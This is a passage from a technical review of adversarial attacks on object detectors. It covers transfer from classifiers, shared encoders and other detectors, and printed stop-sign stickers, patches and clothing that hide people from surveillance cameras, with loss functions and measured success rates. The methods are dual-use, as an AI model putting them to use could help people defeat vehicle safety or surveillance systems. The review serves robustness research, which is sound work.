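Here θₗ and θ′ₗ are the normalised feature vectors of the original and altered images at one position in layer l. The inner sum runs over all Hₗ × Wₗ positions, and ωₗ weights the channels. The attacker minimises λD plus a loss that is lower when the classifier gets the image wrong. The attack can change pixels a lot as long as the VGG features change little, and the result often looks like a change in lighting or contrast.

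Wang, Wu and colleagues optimised 1,000 adversarial images on each of four classifiers and tested them on two detectors. They counted an attack as successful if the detector gave the image no label or a wrong one. They combined the method with the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) and with MI-FGSM.

| Classifier | YOLOv3, C&W | Faster R-CNN, C&W | YOLOv3, MI-FGSM | Faster R-CNN, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
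| ResNet-50 | 25.0% | 47.8% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| VGG-19 | 78.8% | 78.2% | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 78.2% | 78.2% | 89.1% | 82.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 78.0% | 78.3% | 89.1% | 82.6% |

The Faster R-CNN has a ResNet-50 backbone, yet attacking the ResNet-50 classifier gave no advantage. With MI-FGSM, all four classifiers did equally well. With C&W, ResNet-50 did clearly worse than the others, but it did even worse on YOLOv3, which has a different backbone. The ResNet-50 images were probably weaker, so the result doesn't show that a shared backbone hurts transfer.

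Wang, Wu and colleagues don't report how often the detectors fail on clean images, and the ImageNet and COCO classes only partly match. The weak ResNet-50 result suggests a rough upper limit of 25% for clean-image failures on YOLOv3, since clean images are unlikely to fail more often than attacked ones. If that limit holds, the other classifiers' success rates of about 78% must be mostly due to the attack.

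It is unclear how much the perceptual distance contributes to the transfer, because there are no detector results for ordinary C&W or MI-FGSM. The perturbation limit for MI-FGSM is 0.4, or 102 out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary attack might also transfer with a limit that large.

### Poses that both models get wrong

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed the object's pose instead of perturbing pixels directly. They placed 3D models of 30 familiar objects, such as a school bus and an umbrella, at random angles and positions in front of a virtual camera. Inception-v3 recognised the typical object in only 3.09% of these poses, although it was right on 83% of ordinary views.

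They then took 13 objects that YOLOv3 could recognise in ordinary views, and for each picked 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. YOLOv3 also failed on 75.5% of these poses. As a control, they tested poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with the same confidence, and YOLOv3 failed on only 19%. They scored only the labels, not the box positions.

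The average covers large differences between objects. YOLOv3 recognised the school bus in 0.3% of the difficult poses and the moving van in 1.1%, but the umbrella in 67% and the jeans (as a person) in 70%.

This result is weak evidence of transfer. Inception-v3 fails on about 97% of random poses, so selecting only its failures excludes very few poses. Combining the two YOLOv3 results in those proportions suggests that YOLOv3 would fail on about 74% of random poses even without this selection. The estimate is rough because Inception-v3's 3.09% accuracy is a median over all 30 objects and the selected poses all had high confidence. Even so, an attacker would gain almost nothing by using the classifier to choose poses.

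Alcorn and colleagues suggest that Inception-v3 and YOLO have the same gap in their training data, since people tend to photograph objects from similar angles. Distance probably matters too. Inception-v3's correct answers were mostly on objects close to the camera, and YOLO had trouble with small stop signs in the earlier test.

### What separates the failures from the successes

The early attacks that failed depended on a precise crop and scale. This dependence weakens an attack, but it can't be the main reason they failed. Chow and colleagues found that even between two copies of one detector, changing the input size undid most of a DAG attack. In the ImageNet results above, adding random transformations to MI-FGSM lowered the detectors' average mAP from 11.5 to 9.5, but plain PGD, which doesn't use them, still brought mAP down to 13.3.

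Another possibility is that attacks on the final layer exploit quirks of one classifier, while attacks on earlier features damage something all vision networks depend on. Dispersion reduction produces the lowest average mAP in the comparison, which supports this, but its small lead suggests a modest effect. The best layer to attack also varies. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, compared shallow, middle and deep layers on 1,000 ImageNet images and reported mAP under attack.

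| Surrogate and layer | RetinaNet | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, shallow | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| VGG-16, middle | 18.3 | 33.8 |
| VGG-16, deep | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, shallow | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-152, middle | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-152, deep | 20.5 | 38.5 |

The best layer to attack was the middle one in VGG-16 but the deep one in ResNet-152. If classifiers and detectors shared only simple early features, attacking the deep layer should have transferred poorly. Lu, Jia and colleagues instead suggest that the middle layer works best in VGG-16 because the pixel limit restricts how much the attack can reduce dispersion in the early layers, and the late layers have little dispersion left to remove. *Demiguise* is also hard to reconcile with the shared-feature explanation, because it penalises changes to VGG's features yet seems to transfer.

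Transfer also depends on the size and kind of change. The poses and the *Demiguise* images differ from the originals far more than ordinary adversarial noise does, and detectors failed on both. The stop sign stickers were also large and visible, but they did not fool detectors. A large change is evidently not enough if the attacker has optimised it for the peculiarities of one small network.

The choice of surrogate and the amount of optimisation may matter more than any of this. Plain PGD on VGG-16 reduced the detectors' average mAP to 7.9, compared with 9.8 for dispersion reduction on Inception-v3. Running PGD for 100 larger steps instead of 20 small ones lowered the average from 24.9 to 13.3, a bigger drop than from switching from PGD to dispersion reduction. This fits the early failures reasonably well. The stickers came from small road sign classifiers, and Gurbaxani and Mishra's attack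 was too weak or too specialised to fool even a second ImageNet classifier.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, links their success on detectors to information about object boundaries. Flattening the features could plausibly blur those boundaries, but the experiments above didn't measure this.

### Encoders that many systems share

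Developers increasingly build vision systems on general-purpose encoders such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels (and is unrelated to the DINO detectors discussed earlier). An attacker can download the same encoder that the target's developers started from, which should make transfer easier.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, tested this on DenseCLIP, a Mask R-CNN detector whose ResNet-50 backbone starts from CLIP's weights and is then fine-tuned for detection. All attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. Retrieval is the share of images for which CLIP ranks the right caption first.

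| Attack optimised on | CLIP retrieval | Detector mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.24% | 24.0% |
| CLIP, with PGD | 0.1% | 20.3% |
| CLIP, with SGA | 0.04% | 18.8% |
| Detector, with PGD | 42.08% | 0.0% |
| Detector, then CLIP | 0.24% | 5.1% |

A PGD attack on CLIP ruined CLIP's retrieval but lowered the detector's mAP by only 15%. SGA, an attack designed for models like CLIP, transferred slightly better. Attacks made on the detector transferred even less well to CLIP, reducing its retrieval performance by 9%. This conflicts with the paper's claim that attacks made on detectors often transfer better than attacks made on CLIP.

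The last row is Liu, Liang and colleagues' own method. It defeats both models, but it uses the detector's gradients, so it isn't a transfer attack on the detector. Its reported success rate on detection is 78.8% in one table and 89.8% in another, although both use the same split of the pixel budget.

Sharing an ancestor therefore helped much less than we might expect, given how well ImageNet classifiers with unrelated backbones worked as surrogates. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Lu, Jia and colleagues allowed twice the change per pixel and used ten times as many steps. The CLIP attacks also targeted the encoder's final output, and fine-tuning may have altered the features those attacks exploit.

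Fine-tuning doesn't always protect a detector. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) introduces AdvEncoder, an attack on pretrained encoders, and reports that it also works on a Mask R-CNN fine-tuned on COCO. The detector's backbone came from MoCo v2, an encoder trained without labels.

If the developers freeze the encoder and train only the layers after it, the attacker knows most of the final system exactly. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, studied this case with DINOv2. Their attacker minimises

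cos(z′ − μ, z − μ)

where z and z′ are the encoder's features for the original and altered images, and μ is the average over a set of training images. Subtracting μ matters because some encoders' features all point in roughly the same direction, which would make any two images look similar. With an average change of only about 2.6 out of 255, the same perturbation could fool both a classifier and a segmentation model built on the frozen encoder. Pulfer and colleagues also included image retrieval, captioning and question answering, but not object detection.

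In 2026, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* set the harder goal of making an unknown system give the wrong answer the attacker chose. With a detector, the attacker would also have to ensure that it still draws a box around the object.

As of late 2026, the evidence that attacks transfer to detectors is much stronger for ImageNet classifiers than for shared encoders. No one seems to have published a test of a DINOv2 attack on a detector with a DINOv2 backbone. For CLIP, the obvious next experiment is to run dispersion reduction at 16/255 against two detectors, one with a frozen encoder and one with a fine-tuned one. This would show whether fine-tuning protected DenseCLIP or the attacks were too weak.

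## Transfer from one detector to another

An attacker who has no access to the target can optimise on another detector instead of a classifier. The loss then covers boxes and scores from the start, but the surrogate can still differ from the target in five ways:

- Training data: the two have the same design but learned from different images.
- Backbone: they compute their features with different networks, such as ResNet-50 and MobileNet.
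- Detection algorithm: one might be Faster R-CNN and the other SSD, with or without the same backbone.
- Input resolution: the same weights run on a larger or smaller copy of the image.
- Task: one model does a different job, such as semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class.

Chow and colleagues added resolution to the list because many detectors accept images of several sizes. In practice, several of the listed factors usually differ at once.

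### Early tests with DAG

Xie and colleagues tested transfer with DAG perturbations in 2017. They optimised the perturbations on a surrogate, a Faster R-CNN with a ZFNet backbone trained on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 2012, and used them to attack a target with the same architecture trained on VOC 2007 alone. The target's mAP fell from 58.70% to 13.14%, but the surrogate's training data included all of the target's training images. When the two training sets shared no images, mAP fell only to 30.41%. The shared images may explain the difference, though the second surrogate was also trained on less data.

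The attack had little effect on detectors with a different backbone. A ZFNet perturbation lowered the score of Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 69.14% to 66.01%, and that of another two-stage detector, R-FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone, from 76.40% to 74.01%.

In these tests, changing the task protected the target detector less than changing the backbone did. On a separate set of 687 images, a perturbation made for a VGG-16 segmentation network lowered the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN from 68.88% to 56.33%. One made for the ZFNet Faster R-CNN, which has the same task but a different backbone, lowered it only to 66.63%.

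### Attacking the features as well as the classes

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, tried to exploit shared backbones. Their attack, UEA, trains a generator network, as Bose and Aarabi did for faces. It keeps DAG's class loss on a Faster R-CNN and adds a feature loss:

Σₘ ‖Aₘ ⊙ (Xₘ − Rₘ)‖₂

Here Xₘ is the backbone's feature map at layer m, and Rₘ is a random map that stays fixed during training. Minimising the loss moves the features towards Rₘ. The weights Aₘ are highest where many high-scoring proposals overlap, so the attack concentrates on objects.

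UEA and DAG both reduced the Faster R-CNN's mAP from 70% to 5%. On SSD300, which also uses VGG-16, DAG reduced mAP only from 68% to 64%, while UEA reduced it to 20%. Wei and colleagues attribute UEA's transfer to the shared backbone.

Later tests by Chow and colleagues cast doubt on that explanation. UEA reduced SSD300's mAP by 38%, but it also reduced YOLOv3's by 38% with a Darknet backbone and by 56% with a MobileNet backbone. Chow and colleagues suggest that UEA transfers well because it distorts the image more than DAG does, with a similarity score of 0.652 compared with DAG's 0.999.

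### Changing only the input size

Chow and colleagues also ran one Faster R-CNN at several resolutions. The table shows its mAP in per cent, and the first column gives the resolution at which each attack was optimised.

| Attack | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.33 | 67.85 | 68.00 | 67.37 | 67.91 | 67.76 |
| TOG, 600 | 50.15 | 29.50 | 15.07 | 2.64 | 6.84 | 3.86 |
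| DAG, 600 | 62.89 | 59.82 | 46.58 | 2.84 | 30.96 | 13.75 |
| Proposal attack, 600 | 58.45 | 54.32 | 56.96 | 4.78 | 53.21 | 50.12 |
| UEA, 300 | 3.86 | 11.88 | 18.61 | 18.07 | 16.32 | 17.34 |

Shrinking the image weakens an attack more than enlarging it does, because shrinking discards fine detail. Halving the width and height with nearest-neighbour resizing, the method used here, keeps only one pixel in four. The proposal attack barely works after any resizing. TOG and UEA remain more effective, but they also change the image more.

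### Recent measurements

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, optimised clothing textures that hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above the street. They count success as the share of images in which the detector fails to find the person. Nazeri and colleagues use a different measure in their study of detection transformers:

transfer rate = (AP lost by the target) / (AP lost by the surrogate)

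This exceeds 100% if the attack hurts the target more than the surrogate.

| Study | Optimised on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvSerial*, success rate | YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| | YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81–29.90% |
| | Deformable DETR | YOLO models | 74.10–74.67% |
| | YOLO models | Deformable DETR | 16.19–61.90% |
| Nazeri and colleagues, transfer rate on COCO | DETR models | Other DETR models | 56–109% |
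| | DETR models | Faster R-CNN | about 51–71% |

The lowest figure, 3.81%, shows no effect from the attack, since Faster R-CNN missed 5.90% of people in plain grey in another of the *AdvSerial* tests.

That other test also contradicts the second row. In it, the YOLOv2 texture has a success rate of 79.24% on Faster R-CNN, far above the 29.90% maximum in the transfer results. Both sets of figures fit a test set of 525 images, so a difference in the number of images is unlikely to explain the gap, and the paper doesn't explain it. The low YOLO-to-Faster R-CNN figures are therefore doubtful.

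The transfer rate can also mislead because it doesn't measure how strong the attack was on the surrogate. From the smallest DETR to Faster R-CNN, single-step FGSM has a transfer rate of 66.9% and PGD 54.8%. But FGSM lowered the surrogate's AP by 12.7 points and PGD lowered it by 32.5. Multiplying these drops by the transfer rates gives a loss on Faster R-CNN of about 8.5 points for FGSM and 17.8 for PGD. Nazeri and colleagues recommend FGSM for black-box attacks because of its transfer rate, even though PGD reduced Faster R-CNN's AP about twice as much.

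An attack can also succeed almost completely on its surrogate and still transfer badly. In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025) attacked an R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone on 500 COCO images, changing pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. PGD reduced the detector's mAP from 33.51% to 0.02%. The same attacked images lowered the score of a similar detector with a MobileNet backbone only from 53.74% to 45.03%. Adding a second loss to the attack, from a classifier trained on noisy images, lowered that score further, to 43.31%. The MobileNet detector has the higher clean score although MobileNet is the smaller network, so the two detectors' scores may not use the same measure.

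### Does transfer follow the architecture family?

*AdvSerial* concludes that transfer is strongest within a family, and attributes the weaker transfer between families to different detection heads and training objectives. Some of the evidence fits, such as the 87.05% from YOLOv5 to YOLOv2 and the high rates among DETR models. But the Deformable DETR texture did well on YOLO models, and the YOLOv2 texture barely affected the newer YOLOv12n, which still found 92.38% of people. Several teams have used the name YOLO for quite different networks, and YOLOv12 has an attention-based backbone, so two YOLO models may not be very similar.

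The TOG results of Chow and colleagues fit the family rule even less well. The table shows mAP on PASCAL VOC in per cent, with every attack limited to 8 out of 255.

| Optimised on | YOLOv3, Darknet | YOLOv3, MobileNet | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet | 0.56 | 60.13 | 72.70 | 73.86 | 55.57 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 74.62 | 0.43 | 73.27 | 75.27 | 59.10 |
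| SSD300 | 56.87 | 42.85 | 0.86 | 38.79 | 50.36 |
| SSD512 | 56.21 | 46.00 | 58.00 | 0.74 | 35.98 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.47 | 68.60 | 75.80 | 78.09 | 2.64 |

Perturbations from either SSD model lower the YOLOv3 detectors' mAP more than perturbations from one YOLOv3 detector lower another's. A shared backbone doesn't guarantee strong transfer either. SSD300, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN all use VGG-16, but perturbations from Faster R-CNN hardly affect the SSD models, while those from SSD512 nearly halve Faster R-CNN's mAP.

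Resolution may explain part of this asymmetry. The Faster R-CNN used here takes 600-pixel input, so a perturbation is enlarged when transferred from SSD512 to Faster R-CNN and shrunk in the other direction. The two SSD models show the same pattern, with perturbations doing more damage when transferred from SSD300 to SSD512 than in reverse. Resolution can't be the whole explanation, because perturbations from SSD300 and SSD512 work about equally well against YOLOv3, whose 416-pixel input lies between theirs.

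Pham and colleagues report another counterexample. A perturbation generated on YOLOv8n, the smallest model of its release, lowered the COCO mAP of the largest, YOLOv8x, from 40.02% to 29.52%, while one generated on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv8x's mAP to 13.96%. A perturbation generated on YOLOv8x lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 27.90% to 5.32%.

Within the YOLOv8 family, attacks transferred better when the surrogate was larger. Pham and colleagues suggest that larger models produce more general perturbations. However, they set no fixed limit on pixel changes, and their attack adds more noise when the surrogate is larger, so the extra noise could also explain the better transfer.

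In these results, a detector's family only weakly predicts transfer. An attacker can use it to choose which surrogate to try first, but the direction of transfer, the input size and the perturbation strength can all matter more.

### Why several surrogates help

The simplest ensemble adds up perturbations made separately. If g is an unseen detector's gradient, the effects of two small perturbations on its score also add up:

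g · (r₁ + r₂) = g · r₁ + g · r₂

Xie and colleagues summed four perturbations, two from detectors and two from segmentation networks, and tested the sum on an R-FCN with a ResNet-101 backbone. It lowered mAP by 15.7 points, from 80.20% to 64.52%. Applied separately, the four perturbations lowered mAP by 3.1 to 6.3 points each, or 19.4 in total, so their effects were roughly additive. The test used only 110 images. The combined perturbation was also larger than each of its parts, and Xie and colleagues did not compare it with a single perturbation scaled up to the same size.

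A better method is to optimise one perturbation on the average loss of several surrogates. Suppose each surrogate's gradient has a part of length 1 that all detectors share and a private part of length 3, with the private parts at right angles to one another. The cosine of the angle between one surrogate's gradient and the shared direction is 1/√(1 + 9) = 0.32. Averaging K gradients leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the private part to 3/√K, so the cosine becomes

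1 / √(1 + 9/K)

When a perturbation combines gradients from four surrogate detectors, the part shared across detectors has 0.55 times the length of the whole perturbation. If only this part works on an unseen detector, the perturbation has about 1.75 times the effect of one of the same length made with a single surrogate. Surrogates with the same quirks would help less, because the parts of their gradients that come from those quirks wouldn't cancel.

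The drawback is that the attacker has to find several different detectors and run them all at every step. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, therefore made one detector stand in for many. They treat a universal patch as something that can overfit, just as a network overfits its training data, and borrow a standard bound from learning theory:

true error ≤ training error + √((log c + log(1/σ)) / N)

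Here c measures the capacity of whatever is being trained, N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − σ. For a patch, the examples are pairs of an image and a detector. T-SEA tries to increase N by slightly cropping, rotating and recolouring the images, and by randomly altering the detector. Many networks contain residual blocks, which add a correction F(z) to their input z. T-SEA changes the output to

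z + k · F(z)

where k is sometimes 1 and otherwise a random number around 1. Every training step thus attacks a slightly different network. To reduce c, T-SEA also blanks out a random square of the patch from time to time, so that the attack can't depend on one small area.

The bound is only an analogy, since it assumes independent examples and the variants of one network are closely related. The method still outperformed an older attack, AdvPatch, in T-SEA's own tests. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, AdvPatch lowered the average AP of seven unseen detectors to 36.46%, and T-SEA lowered it to 9.16%. With YOLOv3, the averages were 57.19% and 40.28%. Switching T-SEA's surrogate from YOLOv3 to YOLOv2 therefore lowered the average AP more than adding the self-ensemble did with either surrogate.

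The published T-SEA patch had no such advantage on the rendered pedestrians in *AdvSerial*, where it succeeded on 22.86% of images with Faster R-CNN, compared with 25.71% for AdvPatch. Researchers have also tried an attention-based ensemble on phones and cameras, as described below with the tests on commercial products.

### What a low transfer rate shows

A failed transfer shows that one perturbation, made in one way on one surrogate, didn't work on the target. This matters if the attacker has no better option. It is weak evidence of the target's robustness, because even a direct attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

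SSD300 kept 75.80% mAP, almost its clean score, under the perturbation from Faster R-CNN. Its mAP fell to 58.00% under the perturbation from SSD512 and to 0.86% under a direct attack. All three attacks had the same pixel limit, so anyone who had tried only the first would have thought SSD300 nearly immune.

The MobileNet result is ambiguous for the same reason. The detector may be robust, or the perturbation may depend on details of ResNet-50. Attacking the MobileNet detector directly could show which explanation is right, but Lei and colleagues report no such attack.

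Low transfer also offers limited protection to a system that combines several detectors, which Nazeri and colleagues suggest as a defence. An attacker who knows which detectors the system uses can attack them all at once. Perturbations made for a ZFNet detector and a VGG-16 detector hardly transferred between the two, but when Xie and colleagues added the perturbations together, the same altered images reduced the ZFNet detector to 3.98% and the VGG-16 detector to 7.00%.

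## Printed and worn attacks on known detectors

Most attackers can only change what the camera sees, for example with a printed sign or a shirt, because they cannot edit the image before it reaches the detector. In most of the experiments below, the attacker still knows the detector's weights, but the camera never records exactly the optimised pattern. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, note that physical attacks therefore need stronger patterns than digital ones.

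### Expectation over transformation

A perturbation optimised for one exact image often stops working when the camera moves or the light changes. The standard remedy is to optimise the average result over many random versions of the pattern. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this method for classifiers as expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker solves

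maximise over x′: E_{t∼T} [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

x is the original pattern, x′ is the altered one, y is the label the attacker wants, and t is a random transformation drawn from a distribution T. The distance d keeps the object looking like the original, and λ sets its weight. To hide an object from a detector, the attacker replaces the first term with the object's score and minimises it.

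| Random change during optimisation | Physical cause |
|---|---|
| Rescaling | Distance from the camera |
| Rotation within the image | A tilted camera or object |
| 3D rotation and perspective | Viewing angle |
| Adding to or multiplying all pixel values | Lighting |
| Random noise on each pixel | The camera's sensor |
| An error in each colour channel | The printer |
| A new background | The scene behind the object |

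At each step, the attacker draws a batch of transformations and averages the gradients. This works even when the transformation renders a 3D object, because for a fixed viewpoint and lighting, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The transformation is then t(x) = Mx + b, where x is the texture. If g is the gradient with respect to the rendered picture, the gradient with respect to the texture is Mᵀg.

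Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised texture and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. An ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. They found that making an attack work under a wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible change to the object.

EOT optimises an average, but an attacker who wants to hide an object reliably needs its score to stay below the detector's threshold under every condition. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the attacker samples ten distances. One pattern lowers the score to 0.05 at nine distances but leaves it at 0.90 at the tenth, for an average of 0.135. Another lowers it to 0.20 at every distance, so its average is 0.20. The first pattern is better under EOT's objective, although only the second hides the object at all ten distances.

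Many attacks add two penalties to the loss. The non-printability score is the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour a printer can produce, summed over the pattern. Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it favours smooth patterns, which lose less detail at a distance, where the camera blends neighbouring pixels.

### Stop signs

Detectors had coped easily with stop signs altered to fool classifiers. In December 2017, the team that reported this showed that patterns optimised on a detector could do better. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, used real footage in place of random transformations. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each, and marked the sign's eight corners by hand so that software could project a candidate pattern into every frame. They then minimised

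Φ(p) = (1/N) Σᵢ max_b s(b, i)

where s(b, i) is Faster R-CNN's stop sign score for box b in frame i, with pattern p on the sign.

An almost invisible change could hide a sign in a single image, but a pattern that worked across all the frames had to be conspicuous. Lu and colleagues printed signs with three such patterns and filmed them from a car. The two milder patterns had little effect: Faster R-CNN detected those signs in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for ordinary signs nearby. It detected the sign with the most extreme pattern in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for an ordinary sign, but the effect of this pattern appears smaller when their counts by distance are added up.

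| Distance | Altered sign found | Ordinary sign found |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 14 of 89 frames (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) |
| Medium | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) |
| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) |

A car that detects the sign only at close range may still have time to stop. Up close against a bright sky, the pattern had no effect, and the detector found the altered sign in 48 of 51 frames and the ordinary one in 45. The comparison understates the attack somewhat, because the altered signs were 30 inches wide and the ordinary ones 20, which made the altered signs easier to detect.

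Lu and colleagues also tested the method digitally on a Faster R-CNN face detector, using one person's face. A small perturbation hid the face in all 60 frames used to optimise it, but the detector still found the face in 16 of 20 frames from a new video. With a large perturbation, the detector found the face in only one of the 20. Patterns confined to a small part of the face failed completely, and those on part of a stop sign worked only occasionally. Lu and colleagues suggested that a detector's search for boxes acts as a natural defence.

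*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) showed that localised patterns can fool a detector. They adapted the earlier classifier attack to YOLOv2, which scores 1,805 boxes per image. Their hiding loss is the highest stop sign probability in any of those boxes. Their first patterns failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the image, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation.

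They tested a full-size poster and a pair of rectangular stickers, filming each from a starting distance of 30 feet until the sign left the picture. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Detector and pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLOv2, stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

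The attack used only YOLOv2's gradients, so the Faster R-CNN figures measure how well the attack transfers. They probably overstate this, because Faster R-CNN reported only boxes with scores above 0.8, while YOLOv2's threshold was 0.1. Each percentage comes from 209 to 249 frames, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so there is little independent evidence. There are also no figures for an unaltered sign.

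The effect of these rates on a car would depend on its tracker. If the tracker needs six detections in a row to start a track, a miss rate of 85% would usually prevent it from starting one. An existing track would usually survive, since deleting it can take 60 consecutive misses. Both conclusions assume the misses are spread fairly evenly over the video.

Eykholt and colleagues also made stickers that YOLOv2 detected as stop signs. This creation attack first raises a box's confidence above 0.2 and then raises its stop sign probability, though the printed formula reverses the two stages. With several copies on a wall or cupboard, YOLOv2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers call these results preliminary because they spent less time on this attack and used fewer transformations.

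Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN directly and tried to make it report a stop sign as something else. They averaged the classification loss over all m region proposals as well as over the transformations:

minimise over x′: E_{t∼T} [ (1/m) Σᵢ L(rᵢ, y′) ] + c · ‖x′ − x‖²

Here L(rᵢ, y′) is the loss for labelling proposal rᵢ as the wrong class y′. The pruning that selects the proposals blocks the gradient, so Chen and colleagues recomputed the proposals at each step and treated them as constants. They changed only the red part of the sign, so people could still read the white letters.

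Chen and colleagues photographed each sign indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle. For the sign optimised to look like a person, Faster R-CNN gave "person" the highest score in 13 photographs. It reported a stop sign in three, but gave that label the highest score in only one. However, 11 of the 15 photographs were taken within 15 degrees of head-on. All three of the strongest signs failed at 60 degrees, which Chen and colleagues attribute to leaving this kind of distortion out of the optimisation. Weaker, less visible versions of the signs did much worse.

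They then drove towards the signs in a car park, with an ordinary stop sign alongside as a control. Faster R-CNN detected the ordinary sign in every frame.

| Sign optimised to be | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| A sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Anything but a stop sign | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

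This experiment is the most convincing of the stop sign tests because the control rules out distance and lighting as the cause. It also shows that results can depend heavily on the set-up, since the "anything but a stop sign" version was never detected as a stop sign from the car, but indoors Faster R-CNN found a stop sign in 5 of its 15 photographs.

Chen and colleagues also ran the indoor photographs through seven other detectors. Six of them found a stop sign in all 15 pictures of the "anything" version. The "person" version transferred better, since two of the seven detectors found a stop sign in only one or two of its pictures.

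### From a patch to full clothing

Stop signs all look alike, but people differ in shape, clothing and posture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 centimetres square that hides the person holding it from YOLOv2. They pasted it on to photographs of many people, with random changes in size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise, and minimised

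L = α · L_print + β · L_smooth + L_obj

The first two terms are the non-printability and total variation penalties, and L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. Thys and colleagues also tried minimising the "person" probability, either alone or multiplied by objectness. Both losses tended to turn the patch into another class, and one version resembled a teddy bear. Objectness does not depend on class, so lowering it avoids this problem.

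They tested the patches digitally on the Inria pedestrian images, at a score threshold of 0.4. YOLOv2's own detections were the ground truth, so recall without a patch is 100%. The patch optimized with the objectness loss reduced recall to 26.46%, and the one optimized with the combined loss reduced it to 39.31%. The patch optimized with the "person" loss reduced it only to 77.58%. A patch of random noise left recall at 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains only a small part of the effect.

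Thys and colleagues give no comparable figure for the printed patch. They filmed people holding it and report that it generally worked well when positioned correctly. It did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

Later attacks cover the whole body, so the pattern stays visible as a person turns. Researchers imitate folds in the cloth by warping the texture at random. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also shifted the texture by random amounts during optimisation. They filmed two people turning in a circle in a printed shirt and trousers, and an undefended Faster R-CNN missed them in 96.06% of frames. A miss means that no "person" box scoring above 0.5 had an IoU above 0.5 with the person, so a badly placed box also counts as a success for the attacker.

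Walking and bending are harder to handle than turning on the spot. Li, Liang and Xiao (2025), in *UV-Attack*, extended EOT to body poses:

minimise E [ S(θ, η, τ, b) ]

where S is the person's detection score and the average runs over random poses θ, camera positions η, lighting τ and backgrounds b. A neural model of the person renders poses that were never filmed, and it keeps the texture separate from the body's shape so that the attacker can change the clothing. In physical tests with free movement, the attack succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 25% for an earlier clothing attack that assumed a fixed pose.

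*UV-Attack* did less well when other researchers tested it. *VFACamou* (2026) compared it with a newer method on eight detectors and reports success rates for *UV-Attack* from 5.08% on YOLOv9 to 72.02% on Mask R-CNN. Researchers have little incentive to tune a rival's attack, but the wide range shows that a single success rate is little guide to results on other detectors. The same caution applies to *AdvTiles* (2026), a more recent clothing attack with an average success rate of 86.2% over several detectors.

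Huang and colleagues tested their *AdvSerial* clothing physically in more detail. They filmed people with a surveillance camera 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors. The table shows how often YOLOv5n, the detector they had optimised against, found the person. AdvTexture and AdvReal are earlier clothing attacks.

| Movement | Ordinary clothes | AdvTexture | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
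| Standing | 100% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Turning | 100% | 21.7% | 23.4% | 17.6% |
| Swinging arms | 100% | 61.3% | 52.2% | 29.3% |
| Walking | 100% | 53.3% | 57.4% | 35.6% |
| Running | 100% | 48.9% | 41.8% | 15.8% |

All three hide a person who stands still about equally well, so most of the difference between them appears only when the person moves. Viewing direction also matters, and patterns optimised for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 hardly worked from some angles behind the person.

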